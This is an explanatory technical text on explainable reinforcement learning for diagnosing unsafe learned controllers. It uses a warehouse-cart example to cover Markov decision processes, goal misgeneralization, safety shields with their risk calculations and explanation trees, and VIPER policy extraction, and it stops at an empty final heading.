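# Explaining learned controllers and policies to diagnose unsafe behaviour

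## Learned controllers, unsafe behaviour and levels of explanation

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next. A thermostat contains a very simple one, and the software that steers a delivery robot is a more complex example. In a learned controller, the rule for acting comes from training and is usually stored in a neural network. The practical reason for training a controller is that a robot must continuously turn camera images and other sensor data into motor commands, and this mapping is notoriously difficult to design by hand (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Training spares engineers that work, but it produces a large set of numbers rather than a readable rule, so nobody can simply look up why the robot did something dangerous. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the research field that addresses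 this problem.

### How a policy works and where it comes from

An invented warehouse cart can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The cart drives down an aisle toward a yellow stripe on the floor, where it should stop in front of a pallet. Every run starts 16 metres before the stripe, at 4 metres per second. Once a second the controller picks an *action*, either keeping speed or braking. Once braking starts, the cart loses 1 metre per second of speed each second until it stands still, so from full speed it rolls another 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres in successive seconds, 6 in all. The *state* is the situation in which the controller chooses, here the cart's speed and its distances to the pallet and the stripe. (A real cart's network would have to work these quantities out from a camera image.) An *episode* is one run, which ends when the cart stands still or hits something. The *reward* is a score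 that the designers attach to each step, for example −1 for every second, +10 for coming to rest within 2 metres of the stripe, and −100 for a collision.

Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five items:

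$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the controller chooses an action in each state. To compare actions, one needs the *Q-value*, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

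$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible random outcomes.

Suppose the cart is 12 metres from the stripe, the pallet is just behind the stripe, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Braking now takes four seconds and stops the cart 6 metres short, for a total reward of −4. Keeping speed for one more second and then braking takes five seconds and stops the cart 2 metres from the stripe, for a total of −5 + 10 = 5, so keeping speed is the better action.

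In reinforcement learning the controller arrives at such values by trial and error. One family of algorithms estimates Q-values and picks the action with the highest. Q-learning, for example, corrects its estimate after every step, by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

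where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for keeping speed at 12 metres starts at 0, the step costs 1, and the best value at 8 metres is already known to be 6, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the new estimate is 2.5. Further visits push it toward 5. The other family skips this bookkeeping and adjusts the policy network directly, so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Qing and colleagues note that policy-based methods cope better with continuous actions such as steering angles.

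Imitation learning works from demonstrations instead. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers collect expert demonstrations, choose a network and a loss function that measures the gap between the network's actions and the expert's, and adjust the network until the gap is small. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes these steps and identifies covariate shift, a difference between the states the controller encounters when it drives and those in the demonstrations, as a primary obstacle to trusting the result. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the problem starts when a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, gives the robot a view that was absent from its training data, and its next action is then likely to be worse. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success when the robot runs. The same survey recommends checking the coverage of the data, the amount of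 history the network receives, the training choices and the changes between training and deployment before blaming a failure on imitation itself.

### What counts as unsafe

Suppose every pallet in training stood just behind the stripe, and one morning someone leaves a pallet 4 metres in front of it.

| Second | Speed (m/s) | Distance to pallet (m) | Distance to stripe (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
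| 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 | keep speed |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | keep speed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | brake |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | brake |

The cart needs 6 metres to stop and begins with 4. During the next second it hits the pallet at 2 metres per second.

The clearest reason to call a controller's behaviour unsafe is that it violates a *safety property*, a precise statement of what must never happen. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives two typical forms: a ban with no time limit, such as never colliding, and a ban over a fixed period, such as not reaching an unsafe position within 30 steps. Such properties are suitable for proof and calculation because they are either violated or not.

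Some harm comes in amounts, though. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents the usual extension of the MDP, in which the environment issues costs alongside rewards and the policy must keep expected costs under a limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, writes the limit as a budget $B$ over an episode of $T$ steps:

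$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_{T-1} \,\right] \le B$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the action taken at step $t$.

He also points out that the budget constrains an average, so a policy can stay within it and still take isolated unsafe actions. Suppose the budget allows a cart to spend an average of 1 second per run within a metre of a person. A cart with 99 clean runs and one run in which it stays that close to a worker for 50 seconds averages 0.5 seconds and passes.

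The cart made a clean, well-timed stop for the stripe, so the collision also fits the description of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) applies this term to cases in which a controller keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. In a capability failure, by contrast, the controller no longer does anything sensible. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a stand-in for the intended goal that matched it in training but later diverges from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct, as it was for the cart, whose designers did penalise collisions.

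Under the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, attributing a "goal" to a cart is a claim about which description best fits its recorded behaviour. The definition requires low reward in the new setting, and behaviour that is better predicted by assuming the controller pursues some reward than by assuming it follows an arbitrary policy. "Stop at the stripe" and "stop at anything yellow" fit the cart's record equally well, and only a further experiment could distinguish them.

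### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Detection establishes that a controller is behaving unsafely or is about to, diagnosis establishes why, and repair changes the controller so that the fault does not return. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that most alarms for failing robots reduce everything to a single score, which warns the operator without explaining the fault. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) notes a similar limit to finding failures in advance. A scenario in which a computer network controller does badly does not show which decisions were at fault, or whether they were too aggressive or too cautious. The paper therefore compares the controller with reference policies in the same scenario.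 It counts a state as risky only if a reference policy does better from there and the shortfall over the episode exceeds a set margin, which limits the analysis to mistakes the controller could have avoided.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) sets out the difficulties of repair. Blocking only the actions that lead directly into an unsafe state is not enough, because the fatal action may lie many steps earlier. At second 2, for example, the cart has not touched anything, but no available action can save it. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the losing set. A shield, a component that blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high, has to look far enough ahead to keep the machine out of this set. Retraining changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new faults. Kresse and colleagues instead search backwards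 from the violation for the point at which a safe continuation still exists, and patch only the affected regions of the state space. Their method applies to a class of controllers whose structure permits exact patches. They caution that a controller that fails their detection check is not necessarily unsafe, because the check covers some states that the system cannot reach as well as every state that it might.

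### One collision at four levels

An investigator can ask about a single action, a whole episode, the policy in general, or the computation inside the network. For the cart, each of these four questions has a different correct answer.

**One action.** Suppose an investigator asks why the cart kept its speed at second 1. The network's Q-value estimates are 5 for keeping speed and −4 for braking, the same as on an ordinary day. The true value of keeping speed is −103, which accounts for three seconds and a collision. The estimates show what the network predicts, and here the prediction is wrong. Altering the scene is more informative. The cart brakes if the stripe is 4 metres nearer, but moving the pallet nearer or farther changes nothing. So the stripe determined this action and the pallet had no part in it. These tests don't show whether second 1 mattered more than any other second, or whether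 the fault is a one-off. The findings also depend heavily on which moment is examined. An investigator who asks only about second 2 finds that the cart braked at full force for a stripe 8 metres away, and sees nothing wrong.

Investigators can study a single episode to find which decision caused a collision. They re-run the episode and make the cart brake at different moments. Braking at second 0 stops it 6 metres from the pallet, and braking at second 1 stops it 2 metres away, but braking at second 2 is too late. The last avoidable mistake is therefore the failure to brake at second 1, and an alarm a second later could not prevent the collision, however accurate it was. The re-runs don't show why the cart failed to brake, since a dirty lens would produce the same timeline as other causes.

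**The whole policy.** How does the cart brake in general? Here a decision tree is useful: a set of yes-or-no tests on the state, in which each answer leads to another test or to a final label. Records of many runs, with pallets in many places, would support a tree with a single test:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \text{brake} & \text{if the stripe is at most 8 m away} \\ \text{keep speed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

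This lets us predict future collisions. The cart always stops 2 metres before the stripe, so it will hit any pallet that stands 2 metres or more in front of the stripe, and smaller displacements will go unnoticed. The tree does not show whether the network fails to detect the pallet or detects it but does not use the information. A better camera would fix only the first fault.

**The internal computation.** Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in the network that tracks the distance to the pallet, and the pattern was accurate at second 1. Forcing it to its "very near" value leaves the action unchanged, while forcing the corresponding pattern for the stripe makes the cart brake. In that case, the network perceived the distance correctly, and the fault lies in how it uses that information. Ahmed and colleagues give a similar example from robot arms. When a gripper closes short of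 a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or started to close the gripper too early, but the network's internal activity can be used to distinguish the two. This kind of evidence requires access to the network, and it doesn't show how often misplaced pallets occur in the warehouse.

All four answers concern the finished controller and don't explain why training produced it. For cloned controllers, *IF-CPS* (2026) asks a practical version of that question, namely which demonstrations caused a particular failure. The cart failed because of missing data, since no training run had a pallet away from the stripe.

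*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual levels of explanation miss recurring habits, which lie between the single action and the whole policy. In one example, a music service performs well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for one query in ten. No single choice of the song needs explaining, and an account of the whole policy would obscure the problem by also covering everything the service does properly. The paper proposes defining a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, $m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$, with higher numbers for a stronger habit. For the cart, $m$ could be the average probability of keeping speed over a fixed set of states in which it should brake. This definition specifies precisely what needs explaining, but the paper does not implement a method for explaining it.

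### Local and global explanations, and fidelity

A *local explanation* covers one action in one state, while a *global explanation* covers how the policy behaves across many states. Explanations can also have a scope between these two. A tool described in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) sorts users' questions by whether they concern one instance, a group of instances, or general behaviour. For a controller that balances a pendulum, the tool summarises the general behaviour as responding mainly to the pendulum's angular velocity, much less to its angle, and pushing against the current motion.

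Whether such a summary is true is a matter of *fidelity*, how closely an explanation matches what the controller actually does or computes. For a readable copy $\hat\pi$ of a policy, the simplest measure is the share of $N$ test states in which copy and original choose the same action:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

The result depends heavily on which states go into the test. Suppose a rival to the tree above brakes when the *pallet* is at most 8 metres away. On the training layouts, where pallet and stripe coincide, both trees score a perfect 1, even though the rival describes a safe cart. Only states with displaced pallets expose the difference, and a routine test set is likely to lack them.

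When an explanation lists important inputs or moments, there is no copy of the controller to compare with the original. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers commonly test such an explanation by removing or disturbing whatever it marks as critical and measuring how far the controller's performance falls. Disturbing the parts marked as unimportant should make little difference.

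Some policies need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word interpretability for this property of the model itself and uses explainability for an operation performed afterwards. If a decision tree drives the cart, the tree is the policy, so there is no question of fidelity. But if the tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler model trained to imitate the network that drives the cart, every conclusion drawn from it depends on the quality of the imitation. Even when the tree is the policy, part of the controller remains opaque if the tree tests "distance to pallet" and a neural network estimates that distance from a camera image. The survey therefore treats interpretable inputs and interpretable decision-making as separate matters.

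### How the field arose and how surveys divide it

Work on explaining MDPs is older than the deep networks that now dominate the subject. Saulières's collection includes a 2009 paper by Khan, Poupart and Black on minimal sufficient explanations for MDP policies, and a 2011 paper by Dodson and colleagues, whose program advised students on courses and justified its advice by the later courses that each choice would open up. Those systems could use an explicit model of the problem. Deep reinforcement learning lacked such a model, and by 2016 researchers were mapping the internal activity of networks that played Atari games to see how they grouped situations. Many other techniques came from the study of image classifiers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) objected to treating the subject as part of the interpretation of such models, because an agent that acts over time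 offers more to explain than isolated decisions. The literature grew quickly, and the systematic review *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies from five years.

Those reviews divide the field differently. Qing and colleagues sorted methods by the component they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Two of the surveys appeared in 2025. The one by Cheng and colleagues distinguishes explanations by features, by states, by training data and by model. The one by Saulières, later published in a journal in October 2026, classifies methods first by what they explain and then by how. Rachum and colleagues combined three taxonomies, including Saulières's, into five targets. The schemes correspond roughly as follows, with paper counts where given.

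| Question | Cheng and colleagues | Saulières | Rachum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | feature level | action (90) | action (105) |
| One episode | state level | sequence (13) | trajectory (11) |
| Whole policy | model level | policy (176) | policy (192) |
| Internal computation | within model level | within policy | no separate target |
| Training history | dataset level | no separate target | learning (17) |
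| Objective | no separate target | no separate target | objective (3) |

Of the three rows with a count in both columns, the episode row has by far the lowest counts. Saulières suspects that this is due to the influence of classifier research, since a classifier makes single decisions and has no episodes. The gap is a problem for safety work because finding the last avoidable mistake in a collision requires examining the sequence. He also counts how often researchers evaluate their explanations. Of 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 compare their method with another explanation method, and 55 report a study with users.

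## Explaining risk with a model of the environment

The warehouse cart could still have stopped in time at second 1, but not at second 2. A few calculations were enough to show this because the cart follows simple, known rules. Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations for systems that have many more states and involve chance. Engineers supply a safety property and a model of the environment, and a program uses these, but not the learned controller, to calculate how likely each action in each state is to lead to a violation.

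### Calculating the risk of an action

The model is a Markov decision process without the rewards. Engineers usually write it in a modelling language such as PRISM, as a list of rules giving the possible actions in each situation and the probability of each outcome. It only has to cover what matters for safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings. This model can leave out the temperature and even the drone's destination, which makes the model much smaller.

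Rieder and colleagues define the risk of a state $s$ as the lowest probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps that any policy can achieve:

$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_{\pi}\, \Pr{}^{\pi}\left[\,\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from } s\,\right]$$

The risk of an action $a$ is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities, with one step fewer to go:

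$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Both definitions assume the most cautious possible behaviour from then on, so a high risk means that even a perfect driver could not avoid the danger. When the risk is low, a safe continuation exists, but the real controller may not take it.

A model checker can find these numbers by working backwards. States that violate the property have risk 1, and with no steps left all other states have risk 0. For one step left, the checker averages these values over the outcomes of each action and keeps the smallest average as the state's risk. It repeats this for each further step up to $h$. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

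For the cart, suppose there is a spot of oil on the floor 8 metres before the misplaced pallet. If the cart tries to brake there, the wheels slip with probability 0.1 and it rolls on at full speed for that second. These are the risks over a horizon of 10 seconds:

| Second | Distance to pallet | Dry floor: brake | Dry floor: keep speed | Oil: brake | Oil: keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
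| 1 | 8 m | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With oil, braking at second 1 has a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, since a slip takes the cart to 4 metres, where a collision is certain. Keeping speed at second 0 has the same risk because it leads to the oil spot, where braking is the better option.

The horizon has to be long enough for the harm to appear. With $h = 2$, keeping speed at second 1 would look harmless, because the cart only reaches the pallet during the third second. But if the horizon is very long and every step carries a small unavoidable chance of an accident, an accident becomes almost certain and almost no action looks acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

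The user then sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on acceptable risk, and Rieder and colleagues sort the states accordingly:

| Category | Condition | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | every action has risk at most $\varepsilon$ | every action |
| Critical | some actions are within the limit and some exceed it | the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | no violation yet, but every action exceeds the limit | the least risky action |
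| Unsafe | the property is already violated | nothing |

On a dry floor, the cart's state is safe at second 0, critical at second 1 and dangerous at second 2. The move from critical to dangerous is the last avoidable mistake, which the investigators in the previous section found by re-running the episode. With oil on the floor and a risk limit of 0.05, the state is already critical at second 0 and dangerous at second 1. Raising the limit to 0.2 gives the same categories as on the dry floor, so the categories depend on both the physics and how much risk the user accepts.

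### Shields

A shield enforces the limit while the controller runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed computing one in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They wanted the shield to forbid only actions that could endanger safety. Their shields ruled out violations altogether. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that keep a controller within its safety constraints with high probability, for settings where safety cannot be guaranteed.

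Engineers can connect a shield in two ways. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield lets the controller choose any action and replaces it only if its risk exceeds the limit. In a dangerous state, where every action exceeds the limit, some designers prescribe a fixed response such as braking or landing instead of the least risky action. On the dry floor, either kind of shield would prevent the collision by making the cart brake at second 1.

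Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so its reward was a poor guide to its safety. The choice of limit also affects what an agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in gusty wind. It flew the long way round the buildings with a limit of 0, but with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone.

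When the limit is above 0, it applies to each action separately and does not cap the risk of a whole episode. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps, each offering a risky action with a 0.1 chance of disaster. A shield with a limit of 0.1 permits the action at every step, since the agent could always behave safely afterwards. If the agent takes it every time, the probability of disaster is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

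The gap can be much larger. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a power-management task in which the total probability of reaching a bad state was supposed to stay below 0.01. A conventional shield, which compares each action only with the safest alternative, allowed every action a reward-seeking agent took, and the agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A new shield that accounts for the run's history kept that probability to 0.01 and still allowed 79% of the agent's actions.

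Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose each episode leads with equal probability into one of two rooms, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. A shield acting in one room has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it blocks the fatal action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it permits the action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always fails. So when a shield tolerates some risk, "permitted" in an explanation of it applies to a single action, not to the whole run.

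### Three levels of explanation

A shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for every state without giving reasons. Converting it into a single decision tree helps, but the tree is often still too big to read, partly because it has to reproduce the set of permitted actions for each state. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three smaller trees. In their introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, 4 metres away. The shield has forbidden the car to keep its speed, and a human operator asks why.

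**Level 1 explains how serious the situation is.** Before the controller runs, a program labels every state in the model as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe and trains a decision tree to reproduce the labels. The tree can test raw features of the state, such as a position, or *predicates*, which are tests that a user defines from those features, such as whether the distance between two objects is below some value. Training continues until the tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it matches the shield exactly on those states. In the example, the tree classifies distances from 3 to 10 metres as critical, so at 4 metres some but not all actions are too risky.

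**Level 2: which actions are allowed?** The program finds the leaf of the Level 1 tree that contains the current state and trains a second tree on all the states in that leaf, labelled with their sets of permitted actions. Only critical and dangerous states need this tree, because the answer is trivial in the other two categories. For the car, the tree tests whether the object is less than 5 metres away. It is, so the car may only brake. Beyond 5 metres, the car could also have kept its speed. This threshold shows the operator how close the decision was.

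**Level 3** covers what the forbidden action would lead to. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, 2 metres from the object. Even if it brakes from there, the distance will fall to 0 within the next two steps.

To build this last tree, the program assumes that the controller takes the forbidden action now and the least risky action in every later state. It lists the possible paths to a violation, starting with the most probable, and stops once their combined probability exceeds the limit. When paths begin the same way, the tree shows their shared steps only once. Because the later actions are the safest available, the operator can't blame the predicted collision on careless driving afterwards.

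### Results on ice, on the highway and on the taxiway

All three sets of experiments used an unlimited horizon. In the Frozen Lake environment, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and each move has a 0.05 probability of sliding in an unintended direction. Rieder and colleagues set the risk limit at 0.075. In one example, the shield blocks moving north from position (6,7), and the Level 3 tree shows paths into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08. A single slip is less likely than that, so the danger must build up over several moves. The program stops listing paths once their combined probability exceeds the limit, so the move's risk is at least 0.08.

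The researchers also generated random lakes, ten for each grid size from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields. Computing a shield took 15.4 seconds on average for the largest lakes, and each tree took about 2 seconds. Tree size depended strongly on the share of tiles with holes. At about 4% the trees stayed small even on large lakes, but at 20% they grew, because neighbouring holes interact and make critical states harder to tell from dangerous ones.

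In the highway tasks, a car had to keep 20 metres from other vehicles with no risk allowed. One of the resulting rules is that the car may not change lanes when there is another car beside it. In the taxiing tasks, an aircraft had to stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline and within 20 degrees of the correct heading, again with no risk allowed. The sizes were as follows, counting table entries for the shield and nodes for the trees:

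| Task | Shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

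In the hardest highway task, a table of 232,216 entries becomes a Level 1 tree of 57 nodes and Level 2 trees averaging about 45. (The paper's appendix instead gives slightly under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.) Most of this reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree, since a single tree already needs only 555 nodes. Splitting that tree into levels reduces the node count further in the two variable-speed tasks but makes almost no difference in the fixed-speed ones. Individual Level 2 trees can be larger than average. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes while the others are small.

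The taxiing trees reflect the physics of the model. In the basic version, the shield has to intervene whenever the heading is more than 12 degrees off. In the slippery-ground version, where steering turns the aircraft 5 degrees too far with probability 0.1, the boundary in the Level 1 tree is 7 degrees. Rieder and colleagues could not train any agents for taxiing because the simulator is closed-source, so these results concern only the shield and its trees.

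### Dependence on the model and its predicates

The accuracy of every number above depends on the model used to compute it. In the hardest highway task, the simulated car's speed after a lane change depends on its previous action, so the researchers had to add that action to the model. The model was still not exact, and the shielded car crashed a few times during training even though the permitted risk was zero. Trees built from the same model are little help with such crashes because they contain the same error.

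The cart could also have this problem. Suppose the engineers model the warehouse as it was during training, with every pallet just behind the stripe, so that the model has the same gap as the training data. At second 1 the model then places the pallet 12 metres away instead of 8, and the calculated risk of keeping speed is 0. The shield permits the action and the Level 1 tree classifies the state as safe, one second before the collision becomes unavoidable.

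A shield with a correct model can still fail if it receives the wrong state. The user has to write a function that translates sensor readings into the model's terms, and Könighofer and colleagues caution that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. For example, a cart with a dirty lens might report that an occupied aisle is empty, and the shield would then treat the aisle as empty.

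When engineers lack the data to estimate probabilities, they can treat other actors as opponents who always do the worst possible thing. Pranger and Könighofer did this for an agent that had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The resulting safety guarantee holds however the adversary behaves, but the shield may forbid actions that would almost always be harmless.

The size of the model is another obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer describe only works for small problems because it lists every state individually. Where no usable model exists, a trained network can estimate risk instead, but the estimate lacks the guarantees of a calculation from a model.

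The trees also need good predicates to stay short. A tree that can test "distance to the nearest hole" is much shorter than one that lists the coordinates of every dangerous tile. In the hardest highway task, much of the Level 1 tree covers special cases where the car can move to the right-hand lane and then brake or return in time. Rieder and colleagues found that a predicate for these cases shrinks the tree drastically, but inventing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They plan to automate this step.

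Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and mention a user study only as future work, so it is unknown whether people understand the trees. Node count is a rough measure of understanding. An operator with a question about one state follows a single path from the root and can ignore the rest of a large tree, while a short tree may still be confusing if its predicates are unfamiliar.

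### The shield and the learned policy

The most important limit of these explanations is that they describe the shield, not the network. If the engineers replaced the cart's controller with a completely different one, the trees would stay the same. A surrogate tree trained on the controller's choices would at least change with the controller. A log of blocked actions can show where a controller attempts something too risky, and a Level 3 tree can show what harm would have followed, but neither explains why the controller attempted it.

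The risk figures can even look reassuring about a controller that is bound to fail. At second 0 on the dry floor, keeping speed has a risk of 0 because a cautious driver could still brake a second later. The learned controller won't, so its own probability of a collision from that state is 1. To calculate this second number, the model checker follows the actual policy instead of searching for the safest one:

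$$\text{fail}^{\pi}(s,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\;\text{fail}^{\pi}(s',h-1)$$

with a value of 1 in any state that violates the property, and 0 in any other state when no steps are left.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to neural networks that balance a pole on a cart or control a pendulum, with motors that sometimes fail to carry out a command. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the method groups the infinitely many starting states into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure for each box. It still requires a known model of the environment. *COOL-MC* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a policy that schedules bridge maintenance, which gives a 3.55% probability of a bridge failure.

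Even an exact failure probability doesn't explain a policy's choices. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. Across all possible policies, the probability of survival in this model ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained policy reached the maximum. This result did not reveal which inputs the policy's choices depended on. When Gross removed or shuffled individual inputs to find out, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore be continuing an earlier course of treatment instead of responding to changes in the patient's condition. Gross suspects that this dependence would make the policy generalise poorly beyond the model, but the study does not demonstrate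 such a failure.

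## Readable copies of a policy and proofs about them

A surrogate policy is a copy of the controller itself, whereas the trees in the previous section describe a shield. To make one, researchers run the trained network, record what it does, and fit a decision tree or a short program to the record. People can then read the copy, and a solver can search for states where it breaks a safety property.

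### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the tree to imitate the network. As with cloned robots, a small mistake can take the tree into states that are missing from its data. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by running the tree and adding the states it reaches to the data, along with the action the network would have taken in each.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate the tree's accuracy on the states where mistakes are expensive. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

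1. Run the current copy for several episodes and collect the states it visits. In the first round, run the original network instead.
2. Label each state with the action the original would take, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how much the worst action there would cost.
4. Draw a new training set in which states with high weights appear more often, and fit a new tree to it.
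5. Repeat with the new tree. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $Q^{*}$ is the original's Q-value and $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of following the original from $s$. For the warehouse cart on an ordinary day, with the pallet just behind the stripe, the weights are:

| Distance to stripe | Value of keeping speed | Value of braking | Weight |
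|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 12 m | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 8 m | −103 | 6 | 109 |

If the three states are equally common in the data, the state at 8 metres makes up 109/126, or about 87%, of the new training set. A tree too small to get every state right will then probably get this one right.

Ranking policies by how often they agree with the best policy can give a very different order from ranking them by reward. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the best reward lies through an exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. A policy that always moves left agrees with the best policy in every state it visits except the exit, but that one error means it earns nothing. A policy that always moves right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum reward.

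The performance bound makes the same point in general terms. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost (its reward with the sign reversed) over an episode of $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average weighted training error. With enough rounds of training, one of the copies very probably satisfies

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + T\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where the last term hardly grows with $T$. The corresponding bound for plain DAgger has $uT\varepsilon$ in the middle, with an unweighted error $\varepsilon$ and a factor $u$ for the most that a single wrong action can cost. If one mistake can forfeit the rest of the episode, $u$ is itself proportional to $T$, and the possible loss grows with the square of the episode's length. The weighted version avoids this as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states.

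The bound applies only to an idealised version of the algorithm, because the proof assumes a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have. It also limits only lost reward, and a copy that loses very little on average can still crash occasionally.

The weights also depend on the original network's value estimates, which can be wrong. One second before the cart's collision became unavoidable, its network assigned a value of 5 to keeping speed and −4 to braking. The weight there is 9, so VIPER would treat the most important moment of the episode as an ordinary one. Some networks produce no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action, which reflects the network's confidence more than how bad a mistake would be.

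In tests, the weighting made trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

### The toy Pong proof

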